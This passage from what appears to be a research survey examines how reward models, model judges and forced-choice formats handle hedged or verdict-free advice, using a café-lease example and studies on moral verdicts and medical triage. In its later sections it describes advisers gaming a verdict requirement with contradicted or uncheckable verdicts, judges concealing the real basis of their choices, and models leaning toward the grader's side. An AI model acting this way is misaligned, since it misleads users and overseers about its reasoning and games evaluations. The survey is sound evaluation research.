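Human annotators were much less strict. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, they chose uncertain text only 9% less often than plain text. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the annotators read whole answers and the reward model saw openings with no capital in them. Still, this looks like the exaggeration that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, in which a mild human preference becomes a near-certainty in the model. The preference also seems to carry over to the finished language models. Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more uncertain than confident wording before training on human feedback, and the reverse afterwards.

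Model judges had the same weakness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and asked only whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows what share of 844 correct GPT-4 answers each judge accepted, first in plain wording and then with a hedge added.

| Judge | Plain wording | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
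| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

These losses are striking because the judges had the right answer in front of them. Some of the hedges were heavy, though. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named the actor the question had asked about, so a careless judge might have taken it for an abstention. The wording affected people far less. Nine annotators, three for each kind of wording, correctly judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. But they were checking answers against a reference, so we can't infer which wording they would have preferred to receive.

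The same researchers showed that the bias could reverse a choice between two models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When they added hedges to GPT-4o's answers and changed nothing else, it won 22.8%. A developer who chose by that win rate would have released the worse model because it sounded more certain. Larger judges were generally less affected. All five judges are now old, but the 2026 results for reward models suggest that the problem persists.

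### Which kinds of uncertainty people dislike

A simple reading of these results is that people want certainty and the models have overlearned that preference. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's 2018 paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether people want certainty in advice, using 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

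Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes advisers who predicted a baseball result flatly and others who began with "I am not sure, but I think". People rated the unsure advisers lower, as earlier research would suggest. But they didn't rate advisers lower for saying that the Chicago Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, that the Cubs were "more likely" to win, or that the total score in a basketball game would fall within a certain range. When asked to choose directly between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, most preferred the uncertain advice. The one exception was that people disliked "probably" from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

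In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to numerical forecasts. In all but one of their studies, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it included an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

People seem to object when advisers doubt their own competence, but not much when advisers say the outcome is uncertain. The hedge that Fein and colleagues tested is almost word for word the one that Gaertig and Simmons found people dislike. The tests by Zhou and colleagues and of the model judges also relied heavily on phrases like "I'm not sure". None of the three tested whether a model grader would mark down "There's a 57% chance". This is worth testing because a probability is also the more useful hedge. A café owner can compare "about a 60% chance that demand holds" with the 44%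 needed to make the lease worth signing, but can't make that comparison with "I'm not sure".

The sports results may not fully apply to other kinds of advice. People know that a baseball game can go either way, so an adviser who claims to be certain about one looks foolish. A client might be less forgiving of a tax adviser who says there is a 57% chance that a deduction is legal.

An answer can be gentle without hedging. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, people used a seven-point scale to rate answers to personal questions and rewrites of those answers that engaged more receptively with the asker. They preferred the receptive rewrites even when they thought the asker was in the wrong. A rating that deducts points for soft phrasing would therefore penalize something people value, even in answers that give a clear verdict.

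### Answers without a verdict

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have given graders the same practical advice with and without a verdict and asked which they prefer. The claim that people reward noncommittal practical advice is therefore plausible but untested. The existing evidence consists of findings about politics, some correlations, and a few studies of model judges.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each of 200 questions taken from Reddit, GPT-5.4 wrote one answer from each side's point of view and one balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Participants first stated their position on an issue,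 then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it or how.

On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below their approval of an answer that argued their own side, and the two sides' approval of the balanced answer differed by less than 5%. This gives some support to the assumption behind the arithmetic of split graders. Suppose people rate the balanced answer 0.1 lower than their own side's answer on the study's 0-to-1 approval scale, and opinion divides 60–40. The balanced answer then has a higher average than the majority's answer whenever the minority rates the majority's answer more than 0.25 lower than the majority does. A smaller gap would be surprising on abortion.

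These findings may not apply to practical decisions, such as one about a lease. The researchers chose issues such as abortion, which divide people by their values and on which many developers want a balanced answer anyway. The participants were also paid to rate replies to somebody else's question. A person who has to give the landlord an answer by Friday may rate a balanced answer lower than they did. The findings also don't justify evasive answers, because the balanced answer made a real case for each side. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can be free of political slant and still fail to win approval.

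Everyday ratings show the same pattern, but more weakly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models. The researchers counted certain kinds of phrases in the replies and estimated how ratings changed with each kind, comparing only replies to the same message and controlling for the model that wrote them.

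Each additional standard deviation of phrases that refuse or disclaim, such as "I do not have personal opinions", was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. The drop was smaller in conversations about controversial topics. Phrases that present several views, such as "on the other hand", "both sides" and "depends on", were associated with ratings 0.65 points higher in first replies, but made practically no difference later in the conversation. Warnings and caveats had almost no effect, at 0.05 points. Length had the largest effect, at 5.56 points, and lists and headings added 1.93.

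Going by these numbers, a long survey with headings that never mentions being written by an AI would score well. Its length would help a good deal and its balance only a little. Length may be the most likely way for noncommittal answers to win in practice, since listing considerations on both sides takes more words than answering "Sign". However, these are correlations, and counting phrases can't show whether an answer reaches a verdict, because an adviser can write "on the other hand" and still recommend the lease.

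The raters had also been asked beforehand how important it was to summarize multiple viewpoints. They put it at 76 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, yet phrases that do so barely affected their ratings. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such gaps, because a phrase count is a crude measure of what a reader notices. For example, people didn't find replies with more caveats any safer. Still, a developer who asks users whether they want balance will probably learn little about how they will rate a balanced answer.

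A model may decline to take sides in its own answers and still take sides as a judge. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When five models answered questions of taste like this one, with a neutral option available, they were mostly neutral. When the same models compared two answers that took opposite sides, with a tie allowed, their rate of neutral judgments was 72 to 96 percentage points lower.

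Both answers in that test took a position, so it doesn't show whether a judge would prefer a survey to either of them. It does show a risk in using model judges to train advisers not to hedge. If the judge leans one way on café leases, the adviser will learn to give that leaning as its verdict. Model judges can also mark down short answers. When Radharapu and colleagues cut the answers down to one word, such as "Yes" or "No", GPT-4o as judge gave them very low scores. Such a judge would probably give a bare "Sign" a low score too, even if signing were the right advice.

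### When a score overlooks the missing verdict

Even a score designed for advice can fail to detect that a model has stopped giving any. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to stop siding automatically with users who describe a quarrel. The model imagines the other people involved, and any of them, or the user, can veto a candidate answer. Training favours answers that nobody vetoes.

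This method could favor surveys, since a survey gives the imagined people little to veto. To guard against this, a copy of the model first labels every candidate, including surveys, as either endorsing the user or pushing back, and the imagined people respond to that label.

The scores used afterwards are less strict. For general advice, the researchers calculate how often a model endorses the user, leaving out answers that neither explicitly endorse nor criticize. They also use posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, and count an error when the model clears someone whom the top-rated reply blamed. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this error rate fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. They also count the opposite error, blaming someone whom the top reply cleared, but a model that never gave a verdict would have a perfect record on both. Their judge already labels each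 answer as blaming, clearing or neither, so they could easily report the share of "neither" next to the error rates.

### Why a penalty on hedging can backfire

A developer who wants fewer answers that merely survey the options may penalize hedging, perhaps with a scale like the one in *Demands Are All You Need*, which groups honest hedges with missing verdicts. The experiments above suggest that graders often penalize hedges already. An extra penalty would add to that and might still leave surveys with the highest ratings.

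Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to "Sign", 1.0 to "I'm not sure, but I'd sign", and 2.5 to the café survey. The developer subtracts 1 from any answer that a hedge detector flags. If it flags both the hedge and the survey, the scores become 2.0, 0 and 1.5, so the survey still beats the honest hedge by 1.5 points. The adviser can then avoid the penalty by deleting the survey's last sentence, "Much depends on your goals and your appetite for risk", which leaves only flat statements about costs and staff. The detector no longer flags the survey, and its score returns to 2.5, even though it still gives the owner no recommendation.

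An AI adviser that learns to leave out "I'm not sure" also sounds sure to readers, even if it never claims to be. Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on openings that expressed neither certainty nor doubt nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty.

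It would be better to subtract points for the missing verdict itself, and only when the user asked for one. In the example, the deduction must be more than 1.5 for the survey to score below the hedged verdict, because it must also offset the reward model's existing penalty for hedging. The developer could also remove that penalty first. Fein and colleagues recorded reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before scoring. Afterwards the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could already identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't. This is close to what a good rating should do, and it needed no retraining.

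To train a reward model to penalize a particular fault, Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten pairs to its training data, with the faulty version marked as worse. Average disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same. The same method could produce pairs of advice that differ only in whether they contain a verdict. By showing those pairs to people first, the developer could run the missing experiment and learn whether the fault needs correcting at all.

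Corrections of this kind can overshoot. Developers trained several newer reward models on data curated to stop them favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some now penalize length so much that they score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A reward model trained only on pairs in which the answer with a verdict wins could likewise score any verdict above "I can't recommend either way without seeing your accounts". The training data should therefore include some pairs in which the abstention is the better answer.

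## Experiments on order: verdict first, explanation first, or no verdict requested

Developers can get verdicts without relying on graders by instructing the adviser to give one before or after its reasons. In experiments, almost every answer then contains a verdict, but the verdict often depends on how the instructions are laid out.

### One quarrel, four formats

The main evidence comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026). They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Four models judged the posts: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5. On a smaller sample, the researchers compared four formats:

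- Verdict-first: the model picks a label, then explains it in one paragraph.
- Explanation-first: the model writes the paragraph, then picks the label.
- System prompt: the label still comes first, but the instructions move from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions.
- Free advice: the model sees the post and nothing else.

The first three formats offer five labels. Four of them assign fault to the narrator (the person who wrote the post), the other party, everyone, or no one. The fifth, No Verdict, is for replies that ask for more information or give advice without judging anybody. Free advice comes without a label, so another model read each reply and assigned one.

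Only 100 of the 1,200 texts in the sample were original posts. The rest were altered versions, for example with an irrelevant detail added or the story retold in the third person. On the original posts, 22.8% of verdicts differed between the verdict-first and explanation-first formats. The rate was 13% for Claude and 30% for Qwen. Some of this is chance, because a model can give different verdicts on the same post even when the format stays the same. When the models judged the same posts three times in the verdict-first format, the three verdicts did not all match in 8.3% of cases.

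The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable because the researchers chose the sample so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were spread evenly over the four kinds of fault. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. Verdicts on ordinary posts would therefore probably flip less than 22.8% of the time, and repeated runs on this sample would probably disagree more than 8.3% of the time.

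Moving the instructions to the system message, with the label still first, changed 22.5% of verdicts, practically the same share as putting the reasons first. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved and only 21% when the reasons came first. These models seem to change verdicts after any rearrangement of the prompt, so the flip rate alone is weak evidence that writing the reasons first makes a model reconsider.

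The direction of the changes is more informative. Asking for the explanation first produced more verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, 20.5% against 15.2%. Verdicts blaming exactly one side fell from 71.0% to 67.2%, which is consistent in direction, though the two pairs of figures don't quite fit together. Moving the instructions had the opposite effect and raised one-sided verdicts to 78.8%. Perhaps writing about both people's conduct first makes it harder to blame only one of them. The shift could reflect fairness or softness, since "no one is at fault" is a real verdict but also the one least likely to upset anybody.

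### Free advice

Free advice disagreed with verdict-first in about 55% of cases. It gave no verdict in 21.0% of cases, compared with 0.2% for explanation-first. People post on this forum to be judged, so a reply without a judgment leaves their question unanswered. But not all of these replies are evasive. The labelling model's instructions include an example that begins "I can't make judgments", which is an honest abstention.

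The larger change was in whom the models blamed. They put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdict-first answers but only 9.2% of free replies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the free replies as mostly supportive, with practical advice. Most free replies still contained a verdict, though a kinder one, so a developer who looked only for missing verdicts would overlook this change.

These figures depend on how accurately a model labelled the free replies. Two people also labelled some of the replies by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.57 on the five labels and 0.76 on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault. The model did worse, matching each person on only about half of the replies when using five labels. It chose No Verdict for 40% of the replies, compared with 15–19% for the people. The hand-labelled replies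 included extra ambiguous ones, so these rates can't be used to correct the whole sample, but 21.0% is probably too high, and mislabelling must account for some of the 55%.

The fall in blame is better supported, because the labelling model's labels closely matched people's on whether a reply faulted the narrator. In the full sample, 775 verdicts changed from faulting the narrator to clearing them when the model gave free advice, and 100 changed the other way.

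It is less clear that asking for a verdict caused this. The verdict-first prompt also told the model that it was "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and gave it a fixed list of labels, which can change answers by itself, as the next section discusses. Nobody knows which format gave better verdicts, because these quarrels have no answer key. The increase from 9.2% to 38.2% might reflect judgments that the other format suppressed, or a bias toward blame created by telling the model to act as a judge. The models are also old by now, and results on quarrels may not apply to a different kind of problem, such as a lease.

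### The case against putting the verdict first

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) makes the classic argument about order. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, and fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious inquirer lists the signs for both boxes first, then works out a probability and writes it at the bottom. The two pages may look much alike, but the arguer's conclusion depends only on who paid more, so no argument added afterwards can make it evidence about where the diamond is.

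A language model writes its answer one word at a time and can't go back, so once it has written "Sign", the reasons that follow can defend the verdict but can't change it. The model has already processed the whole question by then, including any accounts the owner pasted in, so the verdict may be more like an experienced surveyor's first impression than a conclusion someone was paid to argue for. But the reasons may mislead the owner, who reads them as the grounds for the verdict when the model may have produced them to fit it.

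dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that reasons of this kind are still some evidence, because false claims are usually harder to argue for convincingly. Suppose a model can write a convincing case for signing 95% of the time when signing is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. An owner who thought signing was 50% likely to be right should move only to about 54% after reading a convincing case. The better a model writes, the closer those two percentages get, and the less the owner can learn from its reasons.

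There is some evidence that stating a verdict also makes a model less likely to change its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as the latitude of a city, gave them advice attributed to another model, and let them answer again. The researchers showed the models their first answers in half the conditions and hid them in the other half. Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

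Some of that resistance to changing its answer is useful, since the model overreacted to contrary advice when its first answer was hidden. The model could also reject an answer it took to be its own. When the researchers showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own on a very easy task, it corrected the answer about three-quarters of the time. But a recommendation about a lease is seldom so obviously wrong. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) similarly found that when people are committed to a position and must answer for it, they spend most of their effort justifying it.

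Requiring the verdict first can also produce one that doesn't reflect a judgment. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied model judges that compare two answers. To save time, developers often skip the judge's explanation and take whichever answer it rates as more likely to be its first word. On 12–49% of pairs, three Qwen3 judges wouldn't have begun with a verdict on their own. When forced to give one on those pairs, they picked whichever answer came first in the prompt. In the café example, an adviser with this bias would recommend signing because the owner wrote "sign or walk away" rather than "walk away or sign".

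### Reasons first, with a compulsory verdict

A developer who only wants to get rid of noncommittal answers doesn't need to put the verdict first. Asking for the reasons first and requiring a verdict at the end works just as well. Only 0.2% of explanation-first answers in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment lacked a verdict.

Explaining first may not produce better verdicts. Switching the order of verdict and explanation doesn't flip verdicts noticeably more often than other changes to the prompt do, as it should if verdict-first answers were snap judgments and explanation-first answers were considered ones. A model's verdict may also be fixed before it writes any reasons, even when the explanation comes first.

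Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested this by interrupting models after each sentence of their reasoning and making them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the reasoning on only 32% of questions. If quickly reversed changes are not counted, the model kept its initial answer throughout on 67% of multiple-choice questions but on only 23.5% of mathematics problems. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly reports that, on some tasks, a simple statistical probe could read the final answer from a model's internal activity before the written reasoning began.

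This doesn't make the reasoning useless, since an answer may benefit from a check even if it stays the same. But it does suggest that giving reasons first is most likely to help with calculations. "Should I sign?" resembles a multiple-choice question, and a model may lean towards one answer from the start. Working out whether the winter takings cover two rents is more like the mathematics problems. A developer could therefore ask for the calculations before the verdict and not worry much about the order of the rest.

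Order seems to matter little on questions with right answers. *Reasoning or Rationalization* (2026) tested three models on checking factual claims, with either the verdict or the justification first. Putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and LLaDA's from 86.2% to 89.0%, but lowered Qwen3's from 89.5% to 88.0%. The paper attributes the small differences to the simplicity of the task, so order might matter more on harder questions.

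A model's own reasons can also mislead it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used model judges to grade answers to medical and scientific questions, then trained small models on the grades. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best-scoring models in 12 of 16 settings, and judges that wrote the critique first did so in three. Many of the gaps were tiny, and the advantage of giving the verdict first was clearest with the weaker judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base a mistaken verdict on it.

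The paper also found that in seven of eight settings, critiques matched verdicts more often when the verdict came first. It counts this as better judgment, but we would expect the same from a clever arguer, whose reasons always support the conclusion. A developer who scores advice for consistency between reasons and verdict could therefore reward rationalization.

The best models now reason privately before they answer, so they could reach a verdict first and then write an answer with the verdict at the top. In principle this meets Yudkowsky's objection. As a comment on *Against the Bottom Line* points out, a conclusion that someone tests and sometimes rejects isn't a bottom line yet.

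Private reasoning didn't help the reasoning models of 2025 much in practice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts still flipped. The fairest comparison is between versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict in all three labelled formats on 69.2% of texts when it reasoned privately and on 67.8% when it didn't. For DeepSeek the figures were 61.3% and 58.6%. According to a model judge, the models took a side before weighing both people's conduct in 58.3% of the private reasoning, and seriously tried to reconsider in only 28.4%. Newer models may well do better, but that needs testing, because a model can still spend a long stretch of private reasoning defending its first idea.

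An easy way to use these results is to ask in both orders and compare the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small changes to the story flipped a model's verdict on the same posts where the verdict varied from run to run. If a model answers "Sign" in one order and "Don't sign" in the other, the lease is probably a close call for that model, and its advice should include that. Getting the same verdict in both orders is weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong.

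### Verdicts that hide a conflict

Suppose the landlord's survey shows that the street is busy at breakfast and the council's shows that it is quiet. The advice "Sign, the street is busy at breakfast" would meet any requirement for a verdict, but it wouldn't tell the owner that the council's survey found the opposite.

In *Hidden Commitment*, the study that gave models contradictory documents, the prompt told a very small Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to mention any conflict. It did so in only 35.3% of its 1,500 answers, and in 47% it picked a side without mentioning the conflict. The rest were cut off or too poor to classify. For example, when one document gave 1996 as the year of the first Pokémon game and the other gave 1989, the model answered 1989 and didn't mention the other date.

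The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity which document it was following, and they could often make it follow the other one by altering that activity. A separate, weaker signal indicated whether the model would admit the conflict. Altering the model's activity got it to acknowledge the conflict on 46 of the 109 questions where the instruction alone had failed.

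So choosing a side and admitting that there was a choice appear to be separate processes, both in this model and in a second small one, and a rating that rewards the choice won't necessarily encourage the admission. The 35.3% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a modern adviser, because the questions were about simple facts and larger models may admit the choice more often. Graders should still see the documents as well as the answer, since they can't tell from the answer alone that anything is missing. The rating should also require the adviser to mention the strongest evidence against its verdict.

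An adviser that gives its reasons may leave out the real ones. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled the answers that model judges were comparing as the work of, for instance, an expert, a person or a language model. The judges favoured experts over other people and people over language models. When they explained their choices, they wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead of the labels. Similarly, an adviser to a café owner might trust a letting agent's figures because they come on headed paper, then say it based its verdict on the breakfast trade.

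### How to meet the requirement without advising

None of these studies trained an adviser on a rating that requires a verdict, so they can't show how often such training would lead to gaming. Some of the likely tricks already happen without such training, while others are only inferences from what a rule about verdicts can and can't detect.

Villuri and colleagues found that model judges sometimes name one answer as better and then give reasoning that favors the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs depending on the judge. This happened because the judges chose an answer too early, not because they were trying to satisfy a rule. But an adviser trained to include a verdict could learn to write, "Sign. The winter trade probably won't cover the rent, though, and a better site may come up in spring." A grader that only looks for the word "Sign" would pass this. To catch it, a developer can delete the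 verdict and ask someone to guess it from the remaining text. If the guesses go the other way, the adviser included the verdict only to meet the requirement.

There is partial evidence that models give the verdict the grader probably favours. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for other positions. The models moved 30–50% of the way towards a position one or two points from their own, but only 7–24% of the way towards one four or more points away. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to sway, and a user's hopeful phrasing could decide the verdict in those cases. Most of the models tested on factual questions didn't show this pattern, so it may be weaker when the evidence is clear.

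Models also don't always take the user's side. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to the posts, the models blamed the narrator slightly more often. Requiring a verdict probably makes the problem worse, because an adviser that can't stay neutral has even more reason to guess which side the grader is on. This is still an inference, but a developer can test for it by having both parties describe the dispute, a method discussed again under matched verdicts.

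One inferred risk is that advisers will attach conditions nobody can check. "Sign, provided the neighbourhood keeps its character" contains a verdict and looks careful, but the owner can't find out whether the condition holds until years after signing, and the adviser can claim to have been right whatever happens to the café. It is better to ask graders whether and how the owner could settle the condition before the landlord's deadline than to ban all conditions, which would also exclude the break clause.

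"Consult a professional" is another inferred trick, and it is harder to police. A careless grader may count "Speak to a commercial property solicitor before you decide" as a verdict because it tells the owner to do something, and it is hardly ever wrong. Sometimes the owner does need that advice, for instance if the lease has an unusual clause about repairs. Graders could treat the sentence as a non-answer if the adviser would have written it about any lease. A useful referral includes what the professional should look for and what the owner should do about the findings: "Have a solicitor read the repairs clause. Sign if your share of the costs is capped, and walk away if it isn't."

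## Experiments with forced choice: fixed options and no way to decline

An adviser that must include a verdict can still attach a condition nobody can check, or send the owner to a solicitor. Neither is possible when the only replies allowed are "sign" and "don't sign", and a developer can count thousands of these replies without reading them. The count can reveal a leaning that is hard to see in longer answers. It can also mislead, because some models choose differently when they have to pick from a list.

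### A leaning that free answers hid

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, a Harvard Business Review article, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven AI systems choose a side in seven common business trade-offs. These included whether to sell something distinctive or compete on price, whether to favour long-term or short-term performance, and whether to give workers better tools or replace them with machines. The researchers ran each choice 50 times per model. On most of the trade-offs the models leaned the same way, towards distinctive products, the long term and better tools.

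When the researchers let ChatGPT answer without choosing, it often recommended doing both. They report this only for ChatGPT. A reader of those answers would have thought it had no preference, but the forced choice revealed one.

It's less clear whether the leaning is a fault. Romasanta and colleagues expected a neutral model to land near the middle, but a question that gives no details about the company needn't have a 50–50 answer. If 60% of companies do better with a distinctive product, an adviser that knows nothing else should recommend one every time. The trials with added context are better evidence of a fault. Across more than 15,000 of these trials, the researchers varied the industry and the amount of detail, and the share of answers that followed the leaning moved by only 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. A technology start-up and a traditional construction firm probably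 shouldn't get the same advice so often. But nobody checked how any recommended strategy turned out, so we can't tell how often the leaning was wrong.

The names of the options may also have caused some of this pattern. Few managers would call their own plan "commoditization", and Romasanta and colleagues suggest that the models tend to choose words with pleasant associations. Repeating the question with a plain description, such as "keep our prices below every competitor's", would help show whether the models avoid the strategy or only its name.

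The order of the options also affected the answers. In another 15,000 or so trials with GPT-5, the researchers varied the prompt, including by promising a reward for success. On five of the trade-offs, reversing the order of the options made the favoured answer 19% less likely, so those leanings came partly from the layout of the question. On the other two (distinctive products and better tools), no change to the prompt moved the share of favoured answers by as much as 2%.

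The article treats "do both" as a trap because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. That is plausible for prices, but plenty of companies protect this year's profits while funding research that will take ten years. Fixed options can't distinguish a sensible mixture from an evasive answer. A better check is whether the answer says how to divide the money. "Spend 80% of the budget on the first café and 20% on a market stall near the second site" is a verdict, but a forced choice wouldn't allow it.

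A good forced-choice score also doesn't show that an adviser will commit when nobody forces it to. ChatGPT readily chose between two options when it had to pick one, but recommended both when it was allowed to. A developer who releases the version with the best multiple-choice score may find that it still gives café owners a survey of considerations instead of a verdict. Fixed options are more useful for diagnosis. For example, the developer could give the adviser fifty leases, including some that any accountant would refuse, and see whether it answers "Sign" to nearly all of them.

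### The dispute over emergency triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Researchers disagree about whether it has a dangerous fault in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) or whether the fixed options used to test it created the apparent fault.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Each came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to give an explanation, a level of confidence and one of four letters, from A for "monitor at home" to D for "go to the emergency department". In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department, an error doctors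 call under-triage.

The 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. It comes from 64 responses to only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

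Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that requiring a letter as the answer caused much of the failure. They gave five models their own version of the asthma case, 25 times with four lettered options and 25 times with free-text answers. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Letters | Free text |
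|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three of the models gave opposite advice for the same symptoms, depending on whether they replied freely or picked a letter. One possible reason is that a free reply can cover several contingencies, such as "Use your inhaler and go to hospital now unless it works within minutes." A judge may count this as emergency advice, while a model that has to pick one letter may choose the milder option. A developer who saw only the letters would have concluded that these models couldn't recognize the emergency.

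The experiment is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't test because it wasn't available in their region. Language models wrote the cases under one researcher's clinical direction, and language models rather than doctors sorted the free replies. The researchers also used the letter A for emergencies, where Ramaswamy and colleagues had used D, so their test differed from the original in more than the wording of the cases. Across all 17 cases, replacing the exam format with messages like those a patient might type raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%.

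The results with the original study's own prompts are a more serious problem for Fraile Navarro and colleagues' argument. With the exact asthma prompt, two of the five models recommended emergency care. When the researchers removed the exam format but kept the patient's question, only one answer in ten did. For diabetic ketoacidosis, emergency advice fell from four of the five models to three answers in ten, with the judges split on one more. The researchers describe these changes as mixed, but nearly all were towards less urgent care. The samples are tiny, and removing the exam format removed several instructions as well as the answer letters. Even so, free text improved the advice on their version of the asthma case and apparently worsened it on the original.

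ChatGPT Health's explanations also suggest that the lettered options weren't the whole problem. In one asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of poor breathing, but argued that this didn't prove the lungs were about to fail, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The advice to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" follows from that reasoning. The error was therefore already in its reasoning when it picked a letter, though it might have reasoned differently without the lettered options.

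As of December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had faced the same objection before publication. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026) for their article, a referee suggested letting the model answer openly and sorting its replies afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that they had chosen the letters deliberately, to make the results reproducible and leave less to interpretation. They conceded that forcing a choice might change how the model hedges and added this to the article's limitations, but they didn't run the open version. According to Pulse, OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

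Researchers can also allow missing verdicts and record them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, counted answers with "no explicit recommendation" separately from wrong ones. Answers without a recommendation made up 1.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 2.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 4.0% of Grok 4.1's. Under-triage in high-risk cases was more common, at 8%, 16% and 22% respectively, so the models' main problem was giving wrong verdicts. A forced-choice test would have had to record each missing verdict as one of the fixed options.

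A triage score is also easy to game if it counts only one kind of error. An adviser that always picks "go to the emergency department" never under-triages anyone. Ramaswamy and colleagues guarded against this by also reporting over-triage, and found that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to minor complaints. A developer who tried only to reduce missed emergencies might release an adviser that sends people with sore throats to hospital.

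### What moves an answer between fixed options

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve of signing?" might oppose signing, but it might also favour the word "no", favour whichever option comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. A single question can't separate these explanations. Huang (2026) separates them in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking the question in every combination of forms, a method called crossing.

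Suppose a developer asks an adviser about the café lease many times in each of four forms, with these invented results:

| Question | Options as printed | Answers "yes" | Favours signing |
|---|---|---|---|
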